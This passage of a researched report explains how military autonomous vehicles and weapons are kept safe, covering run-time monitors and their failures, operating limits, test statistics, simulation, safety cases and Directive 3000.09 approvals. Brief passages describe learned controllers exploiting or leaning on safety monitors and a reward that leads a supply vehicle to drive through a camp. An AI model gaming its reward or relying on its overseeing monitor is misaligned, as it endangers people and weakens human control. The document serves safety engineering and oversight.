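The laboratory also estimates that flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of these, or almost three quarters of all F-16 deaths. This is a forecast, and the laboratory helped develop the system. The count of saves also leaves out needless recoveries and any crashes that happened despite the system. Still, a jet that was seconds from the ground and flew home is strong evidence, and other services are convinced. Israel is buying the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week reports that the US Navy will start putting it on two types of carrier jet.

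These results apply only partly to a learned controller. The system does not need the reason for a dive, whether a pilot or a neural network is flying. But a pilot tries to stay away from the ground, while a network that has learned to win mock fights may keep flying along the limit and trigger the monitor hundreds of times. A pilot also knows what to do on regaining control, whereas a network whose training included no recoveries may respond badly when it regains control in a steep climb it did not command. Engineers can address this by including the monitor in training, but the network may then learn to rely on it.

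Terrain is also fixed, so a monitor can look it up on a map. A monitor that protects people or other vehicles has to find them with sensors, which is much harder. The design that Hobbs and colleagues analyzed, for a neural network flying in formation, needs this second kind of monitor as well, because other aircraft aren't on any map.

### How monitors fail

A monitor can fail through the same fault as the controller it watches. On May 6, 2023, an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff, in cloud. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the navigation system and Auto GCAS, the backup against a pilot's mistakes, both failed within 30 seconds. Pacific Air Forces' *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Osan Air Base F-16C mishap* adds that the instruments showed a false horizon "with no failure indications." The pilot had neither reliable instruments nor the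 backup, and the jet crashed. Giving the monitor its own power supply and attitude sensor would reduce this risk but would add weight and expense.

Sensors can also stop working just when the monitor needs them. In December 2020 another F-16 pilot became disoriented at night over Michigan and died when the jet dived into a forest. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that this older jet had no automatic recovery, only a function that warns the pilot to pull up. The function could warn of a gentle descent into a hill, but it relied on a radar altimeter in the belly of the aircraft. The jet's extreme attitude put the altimeter outside its working range, so the pilot would have received no warning.

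Auto GCAS uses a stored map instead, but it might not have saved this pilot. The jet had also stopped tracking GPS satellites, and it's unclear how well the system would have worked without them.

The same accident shows how the switching rule depends on the recovery action. At one point the jet was diving at 45 degrees and 550 knots. The investigators calculated that an immediate pull of 7 g would have used about 2,000 feet of height, while a pull of 4 g, about the most this pilot managed, would have used 3,500 to 4,000 feet. A monitor designed for a 4 g recovery therefore has to act at least 1,500 feet higher than one designed for 7 g, which is a little over two seconds earlier in such a dive. The 7 g monitor will act too late if a damaged wing can deliver only 4 g, but a monitor always set for the worst case will interrupt many pilots who were in no danger.

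In some places, no safe recovery is possible. The patrol drone needs about 318 meters to turn around, so the monitor cannot turn it around once it is inside a valley 250 meters wide. The rule must therefore keep the drone from entering the valley. This requires checking continuously whether a way out still exists, as well as whether the drone has reached a limit.

Two monitors can also conflict, as when the boundary monitor commands a right turn while the collision monitor commands a left one. Designers can rank them so that avoiding an aircraft takes priority over staying inside the boundary. The vehicle may then cross the boundary, and anyone on the other side should know that this can happen.

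### Limits on time, area and motion

The department recommends limits on how long an autonomous function may run, where it may run, and how it may move the vehicle. It leaves each program to set the specific limits.

A time limit makes permission expire. An operator might allow a drone to search by itself for ten minutes, after which it needs permission again. This protects against the operator forgetting about the drone or the situation changing. But the autonomous function shouldn't just stop when the time runs out, because the drone may be in the middle of a landing. The drone should finish or break off the maneuver in a way the designers have planned.

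An area limit keeps the drone away from people and borders, but it depends on the drone's position estimate, which an enemy may jam or falsify. Adding limits on time and speed provides some backup, because they restrict how far the drone can travel without relying on GPS. A drone that flies for ten minutes at an airspeed of no more than 30 meters per second can't get more than 18 kilometers from where it started in still air, or 24 kilometers with a 10-meter-per-second tailwind. It can't reach a town 30 kilometers away before its permission expires, even if its position estimate is wrong.

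Motion limits cap speed, acceleration or bank angle, for example to keep a truck from tipping over. A cap that is too low can also be dangerous. A bank limit of 30 degrees keeps the patrol drone well away from a stall, but it may prevent a sharp turn to avoid another aircraft. The drone could have a higher limit for emergencies, provided that the ordinary mission software can't declare an emergency.

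### Switching functions on and off

Commanders may want to turn off an autonomous function that has misbehaved, or allow one they have come to trust somewhat. The department recommends restricting this control for functions meant to reduce risk. Otherwise, someone who wants the vehicle to go faster could switch off the obstacle detector.

Designers can approve a short list of configurations, such as transit, search and recovery, and write software that blocks all others, so they don't have to check every combination of functions. Commanders lose some flexibility because they can't create a new configuration during a battle, but that is probably the worst time to test one.

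The timing of a mode change also matters. If an operator turns off automatic steering while the truck is swerving around a rock, nobody may be holding the wheel. The department advises that a system be in a verifiable safe state before it changes modes, unless the new mode is "safer" in the circumstances. An operator trying to stop a runaway truck, for example, can't wait for it to become safe first. Designers should list these exceptions in advance, because the software can't determine by itself which mode is safer.

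### Keeping new behavior out of use

A vehicle that learns in the field can collect useful data without acting on it. In the department's scheme, the learning function is separate from the rest of the software, and the operator can disable it. The vehicle can still record what happened and develop new decision logic, but it keeps using the logic it had at launch. Engineers examine the new logic after the mission and install it only if it passes.

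This also keeps a fleet uniform. If 20 guard vehicles each learn from their own gate, there are soon 20 different versions to validate, and testing one vehicle gives little information about the others. The department suggests returning all vehicles of one type to the same behavior after validation. That sacrifices some local knowledge, because a vehicle at a quiet gate will get logic based partly on conditions at a busy one.

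Developers can gather experience without an unmanned vehicle. One of the department's examples is a camera system on a crewed vehicle that collects data for a pedestrian detector on a future unmanned one. A developer could also run the new detector on the crewed vehicle, without connecting it to the brakes, and compare its output with the driver's actions.

Learning is hard to separate from ordinary adjustment. Another of the department's examples is a drone that learns a new profile of temperature and air density during routine flights. Grounding a drone for correcting its airspeed would be excessive, but a bad correction could make it stall. A program could allow automatic changes to a few named values within fixed ranges and treat any other change as new behavior.

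The department also suggests setting confidence limits. If a learned function's prediction falls outside them, the system rejects it and requests human input. These limits do not catch wrong predictions made with high confidence.

Some systems may have to change their behavior before engineers can validate the change. *Mission Systems ASE Architecture Review Board* (Liu and Noble, 2026), an Air Force briefing, lists a plan to study whether munitions could detect damaged parts and change their guidance in flight to compensate. A missile with a broken fin has seconds to adapt, so engineers can't examine the new guidance first and can only validate the limits within which it may adapt. The department similarly argues that, for learned behavior in general, firm limits allow more learning during a mission without breaking the safety requirements. Those limits have to be very good, because they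 are the only part that anyone has checked.

### Separating mission software from flight software

An aircraft's flight software keeps it stable and moves its control surfaces. Its mission software runs the sensors, plans the route and picks the next task. The Air Force now wants to change the mission software often without putting the flight software at risk.

In July 2026, the Air Force published two sets of design rules, called reference architectures. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) explains that the Agile Mission Suite architecture covers mission equipment and its software, while the autonomy architecture defines an interface that lets autonomy software move from one aircraft to another. Anduril's YFQ-44A, an uncrewed combat jet, has already switched from one company's autonomy software to another's during a flight. This is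 good evidence that the interface works, but it did not test whether the jet would have stayed safe if either program had given a bad order.

The Air Force makes different airworthiness claims for the two architectures. For the mission suite, Liu and Noble promise "no airworthiness impacts for updates because flight/safety is isolated from mission systems." For autonomy, they promise only "reduced" impacts. They don't explain the difference, but an obvious reason is that autonomy software directs where the aircraft goes and how it maneuvers, while a new radar program doesn't steer it. Smith reports that the separation lets the service update mission capability without affecting airworthiness, but doesn't distinguish autonomy from the mission suite. For autonomy, Liu and Noble's more cautious claim is more believable.

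Separating the mission software from the flight software protects well against some faults. If the mission software freezes, the flight software can keep the jet level and follow its lost-link plan. If the mission software commands a turn that would break the wings, the flight software can reject the command if engineers have programmed that limit. This is a large gain for a drone that gets new mission software every month, because engineers don't have to prove after each update that the drone can still fly.

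Separating the flight software from the mission software doesn't protect against a wrong order that the aircraft is able to carry out. If ordered to turn toward the wrong village, the flight software will make a stable turn toward it, because it has no information about which village is the right one. Separation also can't prevent faults in the flight software. The autopilot that miscalculated the YFQ-42A's weight and balance in April 2026 would probably have done so whatever mission software was aboard. Separation doesn't help either if both kinds of software depend on the same power supply or position sensor, as the F-16 in South Korea showed.

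Making mission software easy to swap creates a further problem at its interface with the flight software. The Department of Defense warns that a component with a safe record in one application may be unsafe in another, and that interfaces need special attention. Mission software from a nimble jet might order turns that a heavier aircraft can survive once but not 50 times in an hour. Each order would be within limits, so the flight software would accept them all. The flight software's designers can't know which mission software someone will install, so they have to set limits that cover even the least suitable software.

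## Testing and what it can prove

Even when engineers set a system's limits carefully, someone has to check that the finished system stays within them. No driver is there to notice fog or a fallen tree, so testers need to know how the software responds to far more situations than they could ever try.

### Why nobody can test everything

Weather, terrain, bystanders, wildlife, other vehicles and enemy action can all vary at once. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the possible combinations could easily number in the billions or trillions. Ten factors with ten settings each give ten billion combinations, which would take about 19,000 years to test at one a minute.

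Testers of ordinary machines can usually test a few points and assume that the machine behaves similarly in between. An aircraft that is stable at 200 and 220 knots is almost certainly stable at 210. Where behavior does change abruptly, as it does near the speed of sound, engineers know from physics to expect it. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that this approach often fails for learned software because a small change in the input can change the output completely, and usually no theory predicts where. For example, a detector might find a person when the sun is 10 or 20 degrees above the horizon but miss the same person at 14 degrees. Standard designed experiments, which infer behavior between test points, therefore tend to make such software look more predictable than it is.

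With ten factors of ten settings each, testers can cover every possible pair of settings in about 120 well-chosen tests. Those tests would expose a fault triggered by rain and darkness together, but could miss one that also requires a muddy lens.

A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. In one of the department's examples, a vehicle may have learned to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It would pass a test with 500 clean stop signs, but it would also stop in front of a red barn.

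### How many clean trials are enough

Since testers can only take a sample, they need to know how much a sample proves. Suppose they run the supply vehicle's lost-link test n times and the vehicle never overruns its 15 meters. If the true chance of an overrun is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of clean runs needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. For small p, this number is about 3/p.

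The team therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs to support a claim of less than one overrun in 1,000, and about 3 million for one in a million. At ten minutes a run, 3,000 runs take 500 hours and 3 million take 57 years of driving day and night. The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. There is roughly one death per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a driverless car would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that it does no worse.

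A failure raises the number of trials.

| Failures seen | Trials needed for 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed for 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7,800 | 7.8 million |

Testers should choose a row before they start. If they plan 3,000 runs but would extend the test to 4,700 after one failure and accept the vehicle if there were no more, it has two chances to pass. A vehicle exactly at the limit would then pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If engineers fix the fault, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier runs tested a different vehicle.

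A vehicle also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. One that overruns once in 10,000 runs is ten times better than it needs to be, but it would still fail the 3,000-run test about one time in four.

All of these numbers hold only if the trials are independent. The F-16's Auto GCAS made 1,670 clean recoveries in testing, which would put its failure rate below about one in 560. But these took place on only 103 flights, and recoveries on the same flight shared a jet, a pilot and the weather. If each flight counts as one trial, the tests show only that fewer than about one flight in 34 would have a failure. The system's record in service is better evidence than either figure.

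The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose one trip in 100 takes place in fog, and the vehicle fails only in fog, on one foggy trip in ten. Its overall failure rate is one in 1,000, but 3,000 runs in clear weather would never reveal the problem. In war, an enemy can make this worse by choosing the conditions. A painted pattern that fools a classifier might appear by chance in one scene in a billion, but once someone discovers that it works, the enemy could paint it on every truck.

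For the same reason, the test result no longer applies when the use changes. The department notes that the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was built to hit fixed targets such as buildings, but crews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Users of an autonomous vehicle may be just as inventive. If they take a truck tested on American roads to Britain, where traffic drives on the left, its clean record is little evidence of how it will behave there.

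### Analysis

Mathematical analysis can cover cases that nobody tests. Engineers can prove, for instance, that two parts of a program will never wait for each other forever, or that the supply vehicle's computer always commands the brakes when its timer runs out. The Department of Defense says such methods can sometimes also calculate an upper limit on a trained network's error.

A proof shows only that a system has the property engineers wrote down, provided their assumptions hold. For example, a proof that the computer commands the brakes doesn't show that the brakes are dry enough to work. For perception, even writing down the property is hard, because nobody can define a person in terms of pixels.

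Analysis can also make the tests themselves safer. A 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, which the Department of Defense summarizes, used STPA on an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. After the aircraft's mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews, but before its first test flight, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. The issues included inadequate software for keeping the aircraft within its limits, some ambiguous handovers between human and network, and a possibly unsafe maneuver for returning control to a human.

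This is one of the more useful published results on testing autonomous vehicles because it concerns a real flight test and an analysis done after the required reviews. It is good evidence that those reviews missed issues, but it doesn't show how many of the 50 would have caused an accident.

### Simulation

Only simulation can supply very large numbers of trials. The department describes simulations that run faster than real time and test an autonomous function in trillions of scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage. But simulated runs prove something about the real vehicle only if the simulation accurately models whatever makes the vehicle fail.

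A simulation can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. It may lack a feature that matters to a neural network but that no human would think to include, such as the way dust scatters light. Its timing may be wrong, because software written to run at normal speed can behave differently when the simulation speeds it up. Programs also often use a simplified copy of the vehicle's software, although the department warns that testing anything but the actual software on the intended processors may miss important failures.

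To validate a simulation, testers run the same scenarios with the real vehicle and compare the results. They need to compare the spread as well as the average, because the risk can differ greatly even when the averages match. Suppose the supply vehicle stops in 14.6 meters on average both in simulation and on the track, which leaves a margin of 0.4 meters. If the distances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 centimeters in simulation and 20 centimeters on the track, the vehicle overruns about once in 3.5 million simulated stops but about once in 44 real ones.

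The live runs used to validate a simulation are always few and usually take place in mild conditions. The Department of Defense concedes that no statistical method can validate a simulation in conditions where there are no live data and the system's behavior may change abruptly. Those are often the conditions a program most wants to simulate.

The Department of Defense noted in its 2021 safety guide that department policy requires accreditation as well as validation for simulations used to support purchasing decisions. Accreditation is an official's decision that a simulation is good enough for a stated purpose. A simulation accredited for testing routes may be useless for testing a person detector.

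### Choosing scenarios to find failures

Random scenarios find rare faults slowly. In a search, software uses the result of each simulated test to choose the next. If the detector identifies a person with slightly less confidence when the sun is low, the search tries a lower sun, then a low sun with a wet road, and continues until the detector misses someone. Other tools look for scenarios where a small change causes a big change in the system's behavior. Testers can also feed the system invalid data or cut its network connection to see whether it fails safely.

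The department suggests starting with large batches of cheap simulations and dropping the scenarios that the system always passes or always fails, since testers learn little from them. Testers can then use the expensive trials for scenarios whose outcomes are uncertain. If the real vehicle behaves differently from the simulation, the simulation is probably flawed, and engineers should correct it and repeat the batch.

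Searching for failures can show that a failure exists, but not how often it will happen. If 40 of 200 searched scenarios end in a collision, testers cannot conclude that the vehicle will crash on 20% of its trips, because the search favors scenarios likely to cause failures. They also cannot apply the 3/p formula to 3,000 searched scenarios without a failure, because the formula assumes a random sample of real use. Programs therefore need both search-based tests and tests on random samples of real use, and should report the results separately.

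### Tests with real equipment

The next step is to run the software on the vehicle's own computer while a simulation supplies what its sensors would detect. This hardware-in-the-loop testing is good at finding delays. The supply vehicle is supposed to start braking within half a second of declaring the link lost. If its processor is busy and takes 0.6 seconds, the vehicle travels another 45 centimeters at 4.5 meters per second, which is more than its margin. Developers may also compress a neural network to fit a small processor, and the compressed version can make different mistakes. But the images are still artificial, and the computer sits on a bench, where it isn't exposed to mud or vibration.

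Trials on a test range use the real vehicle, including its brakes, on real ground. They can also mix real and simulated elements, for example by having a live drone respond to simulated missiles. Range trials are the best evidence about physical performance, but they can overstate how well the system perceives its surroundings. Testers tend to use the same few dummies and vehicles, in weather that is safe for the staff. A network that recognizes one dummy from every angle may have trouble recognizing a soldier carrying a ladder.

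A monitor that takes over at set limits makes these trials safer but their results harder to interpret. If the monitor stepped in 30 times during 300 runs and nothing was damaged, the vehicle as a whole had no failures, but its complex controller had 30. Testers should record both counts, because the controller's failures show how heavily safety depends on the monitor.

In operational trials, ordinary soldiers use the system in a realistic exercise. These trials can show whether operators understand what the machine is doing and notice when it goes wrong. Tests with engineers who know the software well cannot show this. Operational trials are expensive, so there are few of them, and sixty missions without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one in 20. The exercise may also leave out some of what a real enemy would do.

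Monitoring vehicles in service provides data from a large number of trips under real conditions. If 200 vehicles make ten trips a day each, they complete 3 million trips in just over four years. But by then engineers will probably have changed the software many times, and soldiers rather than test staff will have borne the risk. Field records also include only the failures that somebody noticed. If the detector misses a person standing beside the track, the vehicle drives past and nobody reports the error.

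Software can automatically watch for drift, a decline in performance that happens because the world no longer resembles the training data. A drift monitor typically compares recent inputs with the data used in development. It might show that half of this month's images contain snow when almost none of the training images did. That is a reason to test again, but it does not show whether the detector is making more mistakes. The Department of Defense points out that detecting drift may take extra recording equipment that no single mission needs, so a program that will use it has to plan for it early.

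### What American rules require

Much of this is only advice. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) is a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon. It separates guidebooks from instructions and manuals, which set out "WHAT is required". Both of the Pentagon's 2025 guidebooks concern developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system, and neither is binding.

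The binding rules for AI concern operational testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems, while the more general *DoD Instruction 5000.98* covers all systems. Both took effect on December 9, 2024. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which has entries up to April 2026, lists no replacement for the instruction.

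| Subject | Required by the manual | Advised in the guidebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Test agencies must hold back data for independent tests | Update the test data as conditions and threats change |
| Performance | The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy | Measure average and worst-case performance separately |
| Training | Test plans must state when and how often models are trained, including during tests | Involve testers from the start of development |
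| Simulation | It must be verified, validated and accredited | Use the actual software |
| Service | Test agencies must enable timely detection of drift | Record the inputs and outputs needed to measure drift |

The rule on test data is probably the most valuable. Developers who have seen the test images can tune a network to them, even unintentionally. Under the manual, the independent test data must have nothing in common with the data used in development and must include both typical and unfamiliar examples. Test agencies also get access to the developers' training data so they can check for overlap.

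The manual sets no maximum failure rate or confidence level, so test agencies must decide for themselves what makes a test adequate. An agency could reasonably require 3,000 failure-free trials of one function and 60 of another, but two agencies could also require different numbers for the same function.

A larger gap is that the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, because the department considers the test procedures for them immature. The February guidebook lists vehicle navigation, robot motion and automated defensive weapons among the uses of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Some of the functions that most need independent testing therefore fall outside the AI manual, though the general instruction still applies to the systems that contain them.

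For reinforcement learning, the Department of Defense treats the reward as the natural measure of performance, reasoning that any better measure would also make a better reward. This works for comparing two versions of the software, but it can't reveal a badly chosen reward, such as one that counts only speed and so leads a supply vehicle to drive through a camp. The department wants testers to look for this kind of behavior, but they can do so only if they have negative requirements to test against.

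### What an update should trigger

Strictly speaking, any change to the software ends the statistical claim about the whole vehicle. If a program updates its software every month and wants to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 each time, it needs 100 clean trials a day. Few programs could afford this outside a simulator, so they have to decide which evidence survives a change. For the supply vehicle, the decision might look like this:

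| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New brake pads | Stopping distance with full load on a slope |
| Longer radio time-out | All lost-link tests |
| New processor | Delays on the bench, then stopping distance |
| Retrained person detector | All tests with held-back images, a new search for failures, and trials with dummies |
| Move from desert to snow, with no change to the software | Stopping distance and all detector tests |

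The last row is the easiest to forget, because no engineer has touched the vehicle.

After retraining, testers should check the worst cases as well as the average. A new detector might find 97% of people instead of 95% but miss everyone who is kneeling. Testers should also rerun every scenario in which an earlier version failed, along with the tests of forbidden behavior that Fasano and Silva would keep fixed across versions. A stable monitor helps greatly because evidence about it can accumulate while the mission software changes. Even so, a new controller may push the vehicle toward its limits more often, or in ways nobody has tried.

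Held-back test data become less reliable the more they are reused. Suppose developers submit 20 versions of a detector, each with a true miss rate of 5% of people, and testers score them all on the same 1,000 images. By luck alone, the best will probably appear to miss fewer than 4%. If the program fields that version because of its score, the detector will miss more people than the score suggested. The manual calls for the independent data to grow over time, which helps if testers also retire old images.

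The Department of Defense manual requires the program manager to write a post-deployment plan that includes the criteria for further operational testing. The test strategy must also include a plan for spotting changes in the design or the environment that may call for more testing. This makes the program manager responsible, but the program manager shouldn't decide alone whether an update needs testing. He or she has to pay for the tests and explain the delay, and so has a reason to call the update minor. For systems under the central test office's oversight, that office must approve any departure from the manual.

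It would be better for the program and the independent test agency to agree on a table like the one above before the first deployment, and for the agency to decide doubtful cases. Commanders will sometimes need an update at once, for example when an enemy has found a way to fool the detector. The program could then release the update for a limited task while testing continues. The Department of Defense makes a similar general recommendation, which is to certify a system one task at a time.

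### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single source of evidence is enough. A safety case, which Britain already requires, combines several. It divides a claim about the system into smaller claims and gives an argument and evidence for each. The department's guidebook uses the broader term "assurance case", which also covers matters like security. It advises programs to look for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and to answer them in writing.

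The method can save a great deal of testing. Suppose the program adds a person detector to the supply vehicle and claims that the vehicle will hit someone who steps onto the track less than once in 10,000 times. Proving this directly would take 30,000 clean trials. The program could instead show that the detector misses a person less than once in 100 times, and that the operator, working alone, fails to stop the vehicle less than once in 100 times. Each claim takes 300 clean trials. If the two fail independently, both will fail together less than once in 10,000 times, and the program has needed only 600 trials. (The combined confidence is slightly lower, about 90% instead of 95%.)

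As with the two locks in a fuze, a shared weakness can undo this. The detector's camera and the operator's video both fail in thick fog. If all 600 trials took place in clear weather and one trip in 100 is foggy, the vehicle could hit someone about once in 100 times, a hundred times more often than claimed, even though every test result was genuine. To have a good chance of finding this problem, a reviewer has to ask what could defeat both safeguards at once, rather than just check each result separately.

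If engineers adjusted a simulation until it matched a range trial, the two count as only one piece of evidence, even though they may seem to confirm each other. Results may also come from different versions of the software. A safety case that combines a detector test from March with a braking test from June may rely on versions that never ran together on any vehicle.

A safety case can be complete only for the hazards it lists, so its most serious failure is to miss a hazard that nobody thought of. The safety case for the British Nimrod aircraft failed in this way. The team that writes the case usually wants the system approved, so it tends to raise objections that it can answer. Programs can reduce this problem by paying a separate team to challenge the case and judging that team on the faults it finds.

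Nobody has a reliable way to turn a whole safety case into one number. The department acknowledges that overall confidence is difficult to assess when some of the evidence is a matter of judgment. A program that reports "99.9% confidence" in its case has probably multiplied measured figures by invented ones. It would do better to mark unanswered objections as open, so that the official who has to accept the risk can see them.

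## Deciding whether the system may be used

After the tests, somebody has to decide whether to use the system despite the remaining risk. For an armed system, this decision takes more than one official. For example, if a program puts a small guided munition on the patrol drone and adds software that can pick targets by itself, the program needs at least four approvals.

| Approval | Who gives it | What they decide |
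|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | An official whose rank depends on the risk | Whether to live with each remaining hazard |
| Weapon safety review | The military service's safety board | Whether people can store, carry and launch the weapon safely |
| Legal review | Military and Pentagon lawyers | Whether the weapon is lawful |
| Senior review of autonomy | Three top Pentagon officials | Whether a weapon that picks its own targets may enter development, and later service |

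### Accepting a risk

The program manager can accept only low and medium risks. Serious ones go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high ones go to the service's head of acquisition.

A program manager can keep decisions at their own level by rating many small hazards separately. Suppose a drone has ten unrelated faults, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of partly disabling someone for life. Each hazard has critical severity and remote probability, which makes it a medium risk, so the program manager can accept all ten. But the chance that at least one of them causes such an injury is about 1 in 200. A single hazard with that probability would be a serious risk and would go to a more senior official. Reviewers should therefore ask for the combined risk too.

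The weapon safety boards are the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board, the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board and the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board. They concentrate on explosives, fuzes and firing circuits. A board's review doesn't replace risk acceptance. For example, if a board finds that a munition could fall off an aircraft in a hard landing, the program has to fix the mounting or get an official to accept the risk.

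### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The senior review comes from a separate policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which divides weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. An operator-supervised system is still autonomous under this definition, but its operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not.

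Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case that this definition doesn't settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones search for each tank separately, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a human chose.

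A tank driving at 40 kilometers per hour covers about 13 kilometers in 20 minutes, so the original tanks could be anywhere in an area of more than 500 square kilometers, along with other tanks that nobody selected. If the approval expired after five minutes, the area would be about 35 square kilometers. A program could include such a limit in its requirements without waiting for a better definition.

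Which category a weapon falls into depends on what the military intends as well as what the machine can do. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, although their operators still decide whether to attack. A weapon like this counts as semi-autonomous if it has no mode meant for selecting its own targets. A software update could add such a mode, so testers should check that the weapon can't fire at a target no operator has selected.

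### Exemptions and waivers

The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles. A driverless supply truck can kill a pedestrian, but only the ordinary safety process covers that risk. The directive also excludes cyber tools, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Four kinds of weapon fall under the directive but don't need the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
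- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, with the same limit on targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The second exemption would probably cover Patriot batteries like those that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, because they defend against missiles under a crew's supervision. The exemption makes sense where an incoming missile leaves only minutes to react. But it would also excuse from senior review the kind of system that made the best-documented fatal errors by an automated weapon. Patriot would still have to meet the directive's testing requirements.

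All other autonomous weapons need approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. The directive doesn't define how large a difference is substantial, so if a program retrains its target recognition every month, its managers could have trouble telling which version needs a new review.

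In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Testing, the legal review and compliance with MIL-STD-882E are still required. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days after any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Congress doesn't vote on the waiver. The notice requirement also applies to any later version of the directive. But if a new version exempted more weapons from review, those weapons would need no waiver, so Congress would get no notice.

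### Why one approval does not settle the other

System safety is meant to prevent mishaps, while the directive and its senior review are meant to prevent "unintended engagements". These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage.

| What the armed drone does | Mishap? | Unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|
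| Its battery catches fire in the hangar | Yes | No |
| It attacks a friendly truck | Yes | Yes |
| It attacks an enemy truck that the commander wanted to follow | Probably not | Yes |

A drone could therefore attack the wrong truck even with an excellent fuze and battery, or drop its munition on the ground crew even if it recognizes every target correctly. The Department of Defense describes the senior approvals as "supplementary" to those in other policies. The three officials who give them check that the program has done system safety work, but this is not the same as accepting each remaining hazard.

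The approvals also come at different times. An official has to accept the risk before a live test exposes anyone to it. The directive defines fielding as operational use and leaves out tests, exercises and experiments, so a drone can fly armed on a test range without the second senior approval. A commander's use of the same prototype in war counts as fielding.

The directive's definition of failure is sensibly broad, covering human error, jamming, decoys and unexpected battlefield situations as well as broken parts. But "minimizing" failures only means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some such limit is necessary, because a weapon can avoid all unintended engagements by never firing. However, the directive doesn't specify what level is acceptable, whereas the ordinary safety process at least has a risk matrix.

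### Which demands a designer could test

Several of the directive's demands become testable once a program adds a number.

| Demand | Possible test for the armed drone | What the program must add |
|---|---|---|
| Finish an attack within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Start an attack just before the time limit and check that the drone breaks off | The limits |
| Give operators clear feedback on the system's status | Change the drone's mode and time how long the display takes to show it | A maximum delay |
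| Give operators clear procedures for turning functions off | Have trained operators switch off targeting while they are busy with other tasks | A time limit and a success rate |
| Allow quick correction of unintended behavior | Plant a fault, then time the repair and the retesting | A deadline |
| Preserve critical safety features after changes | Repeat the tests of those features on each new version | A list of the features |
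| Minimize unintended engagements | Count wrong targets in a random sample of realistic trials | A maximum rate and a confidence level |

Testing should provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. A program could take "sufficient confidence" to mean 60 trials without a failure, or 3,000.

The best-known requirement, that designers let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," is also the hardest to test. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. A program can still test part of the requirement, for example by requiring that operators see each target for at least ten seconds and reject at least 95 of 100 wrong targets that testers have planted among real ones. Operators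 who failed this test would not be exercising much judgment, even if the procedures required them to.

The directive contains no minimum thresholds of risk or reliability, but the department has made them a research priority for the under secretary for research and engineering. The under secretary also oversees work on "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of these weapons that don't use AI, and works with the department's AI office on requirements for AI.

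### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon had 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and must then review the directive every year. As of early December 2026, no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a version without releasing it. The 2023 text is the latest available, but outsiders can't be sure it still governs approvals.

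The order could push the revision in either direction. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly, programs would have to test more than they do now, because they mostly test a system within the conditions it was built for.

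The White House also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. The methods could help fill the largest gap in the existing guidance, although the order provides for publishing them only "where appropriate".

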